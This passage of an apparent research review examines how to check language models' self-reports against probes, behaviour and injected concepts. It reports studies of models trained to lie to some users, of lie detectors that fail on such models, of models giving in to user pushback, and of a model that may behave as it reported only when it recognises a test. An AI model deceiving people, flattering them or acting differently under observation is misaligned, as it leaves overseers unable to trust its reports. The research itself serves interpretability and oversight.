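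A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself that the model represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and probes with quite different weights can produce similar scores. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions that predicted each quantity and removed one set at a time. A probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72–96% without the stated-confidence directions. This suggests that most of the information is separate, but some overlaps, since the best-matched combinations of the two sets of scores correlated at up to 0.40.

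The relation between the accuracy and confidence directions also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low values from the average for high values. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 when the model only rated its confidence, but it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem together. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that working on the problem interferes with judging it.

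That explanation does not fit the timing. The joint prompt asks for the rating first and the solution second, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has started either task. Its reasoning therefore could not have changed the relation, though the request to do both tasks may have. The +0.26 also shows that whether the directions are "nearly orthogonal" depends on the prompt and on how they are computed.

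Miao and Ungar next checked whether the stated-confidence direction influences the model's confidence ratings. They collected ratings of the same questions under 11 conditions, from extreme self-doubt to no instruction, and used the difference between high and low ratings as a steering direction. On a general-knowledge test, steering moved Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 18.9 at the strongest negative setting to 88.3 at the strongest positive. Qwen2.5-7B's average moved less, from 62.2 to 77.0.

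Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a target for each maths problem and steered the model's rating towards it. For Mistral-7B, expected calibration error fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. This is a useful way to improve ratings, but it does not show that the model could have consulted the accuracy signal by itself, because the experimenters carried the information from the probe to the rating. They could have simply printed the probe's estimate. They also rescaled the probe's output to match accuracy on held-out questions but did not rescale the original ratings, so some of the improvement may come from the rescaling.

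### The same ranking on a different scale

The main question about another result is how much rescaling can achieve. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. For each question, the model read any news articles supplied, reasoned, gave an answer and stated a probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states from the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer would be correct.

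On 3,020 forecasts, the probe and the stated probability ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated about 0.75, it was right 44% of the time.

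Those two figures suggest reading a stated 0.93 as 0.70 and a stated 0.75 as 0.44. A full table of such corrections, fitted on other forecasts, could remove most of the calibration error, and it would leave the AUROC unchanged as long as it preserved the order of the probabilities. Training had already given the probe an equivalent correction by fitting its scores to correctness labels. Sarfati and colleagues did not rescale the stated probabilities for this comparison, so the gap of 0.049 is not evidence that the hidden states held anything the model failed to state. Equal AUROCs are not evidence of this either, though they do not rule it out, because the two scores could succeed on different questions.

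The same paper reports a test on competition mathematics, done after the model had been trained to calibrate its confidence. Once rescaled, the model's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

But rescaling cannot explain every result. For GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe ranked forecasts better than the stated probability did, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.691. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. This model's hidden states therefore contained information about correctness that its stated probability lacked. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", which fits GLM-4.5-Air better than the model in their main comparison.

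### Answers that come before the reasoning

Probes can also serve as a reference for grading reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, from only the hidden states up to some point in its trace. They used the model's final answers as labels, so the probe's target did not depend on an answer key. Ordinary linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance.

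They compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the trace short and made the model choose an answer immediately. In the second method, they gave the unfinished trace to another language model, the monitor, and asked it whether the text had reached an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer together, at 0.435 and 0.227.

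The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the monitor could give no answer while the probe always output one. The probe's confidence is better evidence of early commitment. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, it gave the same option a probability of at least 90% throughout. In one of these traces, on a question about the phrase "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

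A trace like that is unfaithful if it expresses doubt the model does not have, but a model that keeps writing after reaching an answer could also be checking it. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about half as common in the consistently confident traces, at 0.020 per step against 0.045. So expressions of doubt carry some information about the model's state, even if some do not reflect real doubt.

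*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes an alternative to stored confidence, in which a model has no reliable estimate until it has explored its possible answers. The gradual rise on GPQA fits this view, but the early commitment on MMLU does not. Sarfati and colleagues also found early commitment in a larger forecasting model. Without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions and stated almost the same confidence as after reasoning. A grader who uses hidden states as the reference may need to assume a stored estimate for some questions but not others.

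Sarfati and colleagues also looked for influences that the reasoning trace leaves out. They removed one news article at a time from the forecasting prompt. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those the trace showed no change beyond ordinary variation between runs. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. A change in the score can alert a reader that something has shifted, but a single score for correctness does not identify the article responsible, which the researchers knew because they had removed it.

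### What a decoded signal represents

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that even an accurate probe may not measure what a model believes. They rebuilt an earlier truth probe on LLaMA 30b, training it on true and false statements about cities, animals, companies and similar subjects. The probe classified statements from a collection of scientific facts with about 82% accuracy. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and a set of negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions only to 53–60%.

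The probe had evidently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". More varied data can rule out some of these, but researchers can only use statements they can label with certainty, and for those statements truth and scientific acceptance nearly always coincide.

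They also tried a method that needs no truth labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Properties other than truth also meet that condition, and in their tests the probes mostly learned which sentence contained the negation. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

They make the conceptual point by comparing a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite and invests accordingly. Training rewards the probe for predicting accurately from hidden states, whether or not the model draws the same conclusion from them.

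Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Harding for when a pattern in a network represents a property. The pattern has to carry information about the property, the network has to use that information, and the pattern has to be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy on new data is evidence only for the first condition. Training a probe on correctness labels also conflicts with the third, because it favours patterns that match the answer key, and a false belief would not match it. None of this implies that models lack beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann think tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and they treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

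### Truth or the expected answer

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game that isolates the labelling problem. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite bit.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
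| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies is equally an expected-answer probe, because the labels for the secret bit and the expected answer are identical in those conversations. In conversations with rivals the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the truth was clearly still decodable. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels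 may not account for the whole difference between the scores.

The usual held-out test would not have exposed the problem. With another model, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under one version of the prompt with a probe carried over from a different version. Both probes scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

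The game provides limited evidence about belief. The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a variant where Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit from a comparison, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and became accurate only later, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the model in that variant was told to deceive and did not do so reliably.

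Confidence probes can have the same ambiguity. If a model is sure of its right answers and unsure of its wrong ones throughout the training data, no probe fitted to that data can distinguish confidence from correctness. To separate them, a researcher needs examples of wrong answers the model is sure of and right answers it is unsure of.

### Controls, transfer and steering

Defenders of probes have several responses, the first of which is a control task, where the researcher fits the same kind of probe to meaningless labels. If the probe still does well, its success comes from the flexibility of the fitting and not from the property it is supposed to detect. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the correctness labels, their probes' performance fell to near chance. This rules out memorisation, but a probe that detects the expected answer rather than the truth would pass the same test.

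Transfer tests are more demanding because accidental patterns in one dataset may be absent from another. The forecasting probe remained better calibrated than the stated probability on two new sources of questions, though its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on one of them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which fixed probes generalised poorly.

Even successful transfer doesn't establish what a probe measures. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then judge whether their answers were correct. To separate correctness from the model's own judgement, Lu fitted a direction to correctness in one subject and tested it on cases in the other where the model's confident judgement contradicted the answer key. In all eight tests, the direction tended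 to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

This is a failure for catching errors but more encouraging for grading self-reports, because the model's own judgement is closer to what a confidence report describes. However, Lu obtained that judgement by asking the model a yes-or-no question, so a probe that matches it may only be predicting another self-report.

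Probes should have their clearest advantage over measures of output in detecting deception. *Did you lie?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 13 reasoning models trained to lie, whose traces contain evidence that they believed something different from what they stated. Every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, so the support for using hidden states to detect consistent lying is so far strongest for lying on request.

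Steering addresses Harding's condition of use. Martorell and Bianchi added their mood directions to the hidden states and asked a second model which of two replies better expressed the mood. It chose the reply steered towards that mood between 63% and 97% of the time. The directions therefore affect how the models write, but a direction for sounding happy could produce the same result as one for being happy. The readings also shifted when the researchers asked the model to rate itself.

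Jayabahu's steering results show that the most accurate probe need not have the most influence on a model's answers. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, the direction fitted on both allies and rivals predicted the truth better than the direction fitted on allies alone, which ranked the truth backwards. But when the secret bit was 1, adding the first direction at different strengths moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 0.365 and 0.524, while adding the allies-only direction moved it between 0.161 and 0.929.

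## The case for what the model does next

The composer model from the earlier example declined to answer when a mistake would have lost it 2 points. Anyone chatting with the model could see this, and it is evidence about its claim to be 90% sure. If behaviour is the right reference, every self-report is a prediction about what the model will do. If a model describes itself as cautious, it should turn down doubtful requests that other models accept. If it says it refused a loan because the applicant's income was low, it should approve the same application with a higher income.

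The practical argument for this view is that users can always see a model's answers, while companies often sell the use of a model without revealing its hidden states or token probabilities. The answers are also what users care about. A shop that lets a model issue refunds needs to know when it will issue them, and the angle between two directions at layer 21 doesn't help it predict that. This approach also doesn't require anyone to settle what a hidden direction represents, which was a problem for the case for probes.

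Researchers can also remove a piece of information from a prompt and run the model again, which psychologists cannot do with people. An employer who has read an applicant's name cannot go back and decide without it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this method to check whether models know what they would have decided without a piece of information. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 520 prompts about yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, each stating the person's race and gender. They also ran the same scenarios without those details, and compared the answers using the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no".

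When Christian and Mazor asked models to answer as they would have without knowing race and gender, the models' answers moved further from the ones they gave when they really didn't know. GPT-4.1's ordinary answers differed from those it gave without this information by 3.85 logits on average, and the request increased the difference to 9.24. For Qwen, the difference grew from 1.34 to 5.46. A logit difference also widens when a model answers more firmly, so these figures may overstate how many decisions changed.

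### What a stranger would have guessed

A correct forecast does not require self-knowledge, and the best-known demonstration of this comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reviews evidence that people are often unaware of what influenced them. In one study, shoppers compared articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the rightmost about four times as often as the leftmost. They said they had chosen for the quality of the fabric and denied that position had mattered.

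In another study, people read lists of words that affected their answers to later questions. Nisbett and Wilson asked outsiders to guess which words would affect which answers. The outsiders' guesses were unrelated to the real effects but closely matched the participants' own beliefs about how the words had affected them. Participants and outsiders probably relied on the same everyday theories about what influences people.

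A model's self-reports need to be compared with the guesses of a baseline that sees only the model's input, possibly a very capable one. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes this comparison part of its definition of introspection. In its test, a model must infer the temperature at which it wrote a sentence more accurately than another model that sees the same prompt and sentence.

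However, a tie between participants and observers does not prove that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that treating similar answers from the two groups as evidence against access confounds the test. A person with perfect access and an observer with a good theory would give the same answers. In the word-list study, both groups did badly, which is stronger evidence against access than a tie between two accurate groups would be.

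Being more accurate than an outside observer is not conclusive evidence of introspection either. In the experiments reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people were more accurate than observers at describing how they had made a choice, though the observers also did well. According to the paper, this advantage could have come from memories of past choices, which the observers lacked, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation.

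Nisbett and Wilson also limited their claim to reports about causes. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* quotes their concession that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Their findings therefore cast more doubt on a model's explanations of its answers than on its forecasts of what it will do.

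### Forecasting one answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a second model as the outside observer. They asked each model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a certain prompt, such as the second character of its output. They then sent the prompt by itself and checked whether the real answer matched the prediction. Researchers call such a match hypothetical consistency.

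Each model received further training on records of its own behaviour, and the second model was trained on the same records. Llama 70B then predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the second model predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The self-predicting models were also better calibrated about which answers they would give. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions shifted to follow the new behaviour, so it was not just repeating the records. The method failed on properties of longer outputs and did not extend to sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user.

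Song and colleagues object that a model is always the predictor most similar to itself. Someone guessing which jokes an audience will like does best with an audience that shares their sense of humour, and needs no special access to anyone's mind. Similarly, a model's guess and its real answer come from the same weights and share quirks. The models that Binder and colleagues compared differed in many respects, and this alone may explain why the second model predicted the first less accurately than the first predicted itself. When Song and colleagues controlled for similarity in their own experiment on grammar, which included near-copies of some models, they found no advantage for self-prediction.

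The changed-behaviour result does not answer this objection. Further training alters the weights that produce both the guess and the answer, so guesses that were accurate only because the model resembles itself would still match its new behaviour. A better test would train a near-copy of the model on the same records and compare how well the two predict the original model's behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call self-simulation, in which the model internally computes what it would answer and then identifies the relevant property of that answer. One of them agrees, in the discussion under *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the paper, that the hypothetical and the real answer may well arise from similar processing. Singh and colleagues point out that self-simulation requires only the ordinary computation of an answer, not a representation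 of the model's own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that models predict themselves better than others do and attributes this to access to their own learned concepts, but does not count it as awareness of their own processing.

Self-simulation weakens the claim that the model introspects, but it doesn't make the model's forecast less faithful, so the dispute matters less for grading. It would also explain the failures on longer outputs, since a model might compute one character internally but probably could not compute a whole story before writing it.

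Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the same advantage in more natural behaviour. Their system searches a model's replies to real users for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find out what causes it. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the parameters to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. They also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. For each model, the other predicted the effects as well as the model itself did. Predicting these effects is harder than predicting the second character of an answer, so the result does not contradict Binder and colleagues, but it suggests that the advantage they found is narrow.

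### Forecasting a tendency

Overseers usually want to know how often a model will do something across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested forecasts of such rates with nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model versions from six companies. In the sycophancy test, a model answers questions in various academic subjects, and its rate for each subject is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar measured whether the forecasts were higher where the real rates were higher.

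| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the description but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
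| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. When the models could see the test questions, the difference between asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general was too small to distinguish from zero. The figure of 0.35 is less damaging than it looks, because averaging several models' forecasts cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's forecasts separately. Their average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models, so a model's description of itself fitted the others almost as well.

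A low correlation could also mean that there was little to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect forecaster would reach given the limited number of samples behind each rate. Forecasts made with the test questions in view reached 27% of the ceiling in the median case. They also estimated how much of the reliable variation belongs to the individual model:

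share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 on a test of knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 on some tests of agents following a company's policies. The lack of self-specific forecasts is therefore uninformative for the knowledge test but telling for the others.

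Asking a model about itself changed the level of its forecasts. Where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description forecast a rate for themselves 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would never give in to pushback in any subject. The large frontier models were not detectably better at self-report than the small ones, though the margin of error is wide enough to allow a modest advantage.

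Blandfort and Pawar suggest how to reconcile this with Binder's results. A model produces a single answer in one run, so training can connect a forecast to the computation that produces the answer, but no single run contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across a hundred different conversations. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

Questionnaires ask about tendencies in even broader terms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 items written about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Earlier studies had used personality tests designed for people, so a mismatch between answers and behaviour might have come from the questions. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five stable dimensions: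 responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models judged all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the five dimensions. The average correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

That figure means little unless the human ratings are reliable. Contreras split each model's ratings into random halves and estimated a reliability between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the dimension. Even a perfect self-report could be expected to correlate with the ratings no higher than the square root of their reliability, here between 0.55 and 0.78. The ratings also agreed with the model judges' ratings at 0.51. The human ratings were noisy, but good enough to reveal a strong link with self-report if there had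 been one. On guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-report was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the human raters placed it slightly above average.

Verbosity came closest to an exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with 25 models the interval still included zero, and models that described themselves as wordier did not clearly write more words. The choice of rater also mattered, since self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who relied on model judges would have found the questionnaire fairly accurate.

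A weakness of this design is that it compares models with each other. Two models may both choose "agree" for a statement about caution while having different standards for what counts as cautious, so the correlation across models could be low even if each model describes itself reasonably. Blandfort and Pawar avoid this problem by comparing different situations within one model, and they also find little self-knowledge. A more basic problem with the questionnaire is that the models' self-reports disagreed with each other as well as with their behaviour. Contreras included short scenarios with four possible responses, and the ranking of models on these was unrelated to their ranking on the direct statements.

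### Explanations that help an observer

An explanation of an answer is also a forecast if it states what would have changed the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, grade explanations by how much they help someone else predict the model. A model first answers a question, for example whether a patient described in a paragraph has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then predicts its answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A_without and A_with are the observer's accuracies, the simulatability gain is

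gain = A_with − A_without

An observer who is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest possible gain:

normalised gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 percentage points and the normalised gain is 27%. A negative value means the explanations misled the observer.

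The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, with five models as observers. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for every model, with a raw gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations drew on self-knowledge by replacing them with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence of privileged access. The drop is consistent, but the substitute explanations still delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit. The test also excluded models from the same family, which are the closest relatives and therefore the ones needed for a fair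 comparison under the similarity objection.

People may benefit less from self-explanations than model observers do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In some cases, a participant guessed correctly, then changed the prediction because of a plausible detail that didn't affect the model's answer.

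The same explanations helped language-model observers much more than human ones. They helped the weaker model about twice as much as the stronger one, which could already predict many answers without them. The model observer also agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. A simulatability gain therefore depends on both the explanation and the observer, and a large gain for a small model is a poor guide to what a person will learn.

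The kind of explanation also matters. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth gave an observer model either another model's reasoning trace or a short justification written after the answer, and asked it to predict that model's answer to another question about the same passage. For Llama-3-8B, the trace raised the share of exact predictions by 24.0 percentage points, and the justification raised it by 3.2. Llama's traces also improved predictions of other models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit evidently came from what the traces revealed about the passage, which would help predict any competent reader's answers.

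### Choosing the behaviour and finding its cause

All of these grades depend on which behaviour the researcher tests. Mayne and colleagues found an average normalised gain of 6% on moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes cases. In Hong and Roth's study of volunteers, the change in accuracy ranged from −0.02 to 0.06 depending on how the researchers had altered the questions. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from the descriptions of their tests, observed what each model did in them, and used that to predict its behaviour on the real tests. The average correlation was 0.14, lower than for the model's own forecasts when it could see the questions. If a model's behaviour in one version of a situation is such a poor guide to its behaviour in another, an inaccurate self-report may only mean that the model was describing a different version from the one the researcher tested.

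Defenders can answer that researchers should make the choice explicit and tell the model what it is forecasting. Blandfort and Pawar did this by showing models the exact questions. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behaviour only if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged only if it moves the rate by 15 or less. They also discard behaviours that shift with trivial rewording, such as whether the model names a story's heroine Sarah or Anna.

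Researchers can also measure randomness in the answers. Mayne and colleagues sampled Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that an observer who always knew its most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 78%. The gain from the explanations was 36%, so chance variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. These precautions make a grade repeatable, but they work best for narrow reports. A broad report, such as a model's description of itself as cautious, doesn't specify test questions, so the grader has to choose them.

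A model can also make its report come true. If it has just written that it will choose the safer option, and that sentence is still in the conversation, it may choose that option only to be consistent with the text. Testing the behaviour in a fresh conversation, without the forecast, avoids this. The effect of training on behaviour is harder to rule out. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, as Binder and colleagues had done, the training changed that behaviour, and the models ended up partly describing how they used to behave. The researchers could detect this only because they measured the behaviour again after training.

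A self-fulfilling report is poor evidence of self-knowledge, because the report produced the behaviour instead of describing a tendency that was already there. Some defenders may not mind, since an overseer can still use the report to predict what the model will do. But a model that recognises a test might behave as it reported only during tests, and Blandfort and Pawar say their controls cannot detect this.

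The hardest objection is that a report can predict behaviour correctly and be wrong about the cause. Suppose a model rejects loan applications because of the applicant's postcode but cites low income. If poor applicants mostly live in the postcodes it rejects, an observer who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. Hong and Roth accept this, and do not claim that an explanation that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour also describes its internal process.

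The defenders reply that graders can test cases in which the two accounts make different predictions. In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers exchanged the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle predicted the first choice, but one further question showed that the model didn't apply it consistently.

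A follow-up question can separate two explanations only if it changes one possible cause without changing the other. Mayne and colleagues take their altered cases from real datasets because artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients, but real data also preserve the link between postcode and income. An experimenter can break that link by inventing applicants, though the cases will be less realistic. For some causes, there may be no suitable edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves differently because it has recognised a test but doesn't mention it. No simple change to the prompt removes that recognition and leaves everything else the same.

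## The case for states planted by the experimenter

Editing a prompt cannot isolate every cause of an answer, but an experimenter with access to the model's internals can create a cause directly. If a researcher adds a representation of the ocean to a model's hidden states and the model then reports a thought about the ocean, the researcher already knows the state and does not have to infer it from later behaviour or from a probe of uncertain meaning. On this view, the only secure reference is a state that the experimenter has set. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, argues that ordinary benchmarks cannot separate a true report about a model's computation from one that only sounds true, because they contain no record of the computation.

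### Injecting a concept

Several later studies copy a test called concept injection, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran on the company's Claude models. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes it, the test has four steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about dust" and record its hidden state at one layer just before it replies. Subtract the average hidden state for the same request about other words. What remains is a vector v for the concept of dust.
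2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the vector to the hidden states at the same layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The strength α sets the size of the push.
4. Run control trials with the same text and nothing added.

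Another Claude model judged the replies and counted one as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best setting, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The underlying false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

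The injection has to be the right strength. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones dominated the reply. A model injected with "dust", for example, claimed there was a faint speck of it. In another failure, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

The judge's rule about order follows from Lindsey's criteria for introspection. Injection tests accuracy and grounding, because the experimenter knows the state and can remove it. A further criterion, internality, requires the state to affect the report inside the model and not through text the model has already written. Once a steered model has written a few lines about the ocean, it could guess the concept from those lines, as any reader could. Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it has a thought about the ocean, instead of only saying "ocean". He does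 not demonstrate this directly, but argues that a "yes" cannot come straight from the concept of the ocean, so the model must first have registered something about its own state.

The vectors might also have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often. The model detected random vectors only when they were about four times as large as the usual injections, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

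### Labels from undisturbed states

Injection and control trials use the same prompt, so a baseline that uses only the input cannot beat chance. Experiments that take the right answer from undisturbed hidden states lack this protection. One example is the sentence-labelling task in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), in which each label recorded the position of the model's hidden states along a chosen direction. Some directions came from a probe for ethical violations, and others were principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

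The model's success largely disappeared when Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to fit the probe. This is a fair test because a probe fitted to shuffled labels still defines a real direction in the hidden states, and a model that can read those states could in principle predict the new labels perfectly.

Ji-An and colleagues could reply that an arbitrary direction might fall outside the limited "metacognitive space" they describe, in which case models couldn't monitor it. But the principal components are not arbitrary, and the input-only classifiers predicted their labels at least as well as the models did.

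Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. The researchers in that study gave models prompts that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as one saying that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" each showed up in the hidden states, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level after seeing 30 labelled examples. Across two models and both measurements, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.42 to 0.54. Classifiers that saw only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored between 0.50 and 0.57 and did at least as well as the models in every comparison. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names are.

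Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, and the model's predictions shifted towards that answer. Singh and colleagues reply that this would happen even if the model were only calculating something from the names, because the injection would disturb that calculation too.

None of this proves that models cannot read their own states. In a stricter experiment, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) asked models to control a measured internal value instead of reporting it, using a task that required privileged access. It tested four open models on three datasets and found significant effects in some settings.

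### Injected or merely unusual

Concept injection has a different weakness. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my hidden states" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detects only that its state is unusual would score the same as one that detects injections specifically. The truth probe that Jayabahu fitted only on conversations with allies had the same problem.

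To separate the two statements, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. For example, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with apples and that everything it wanted to say related to them. The model's state may then be unusual, but nobody has altered the hidden states directly. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected. The last two columns show how often two of the models claimed an injection.

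| Trial | Hidden states altered | State likely to be unusual | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
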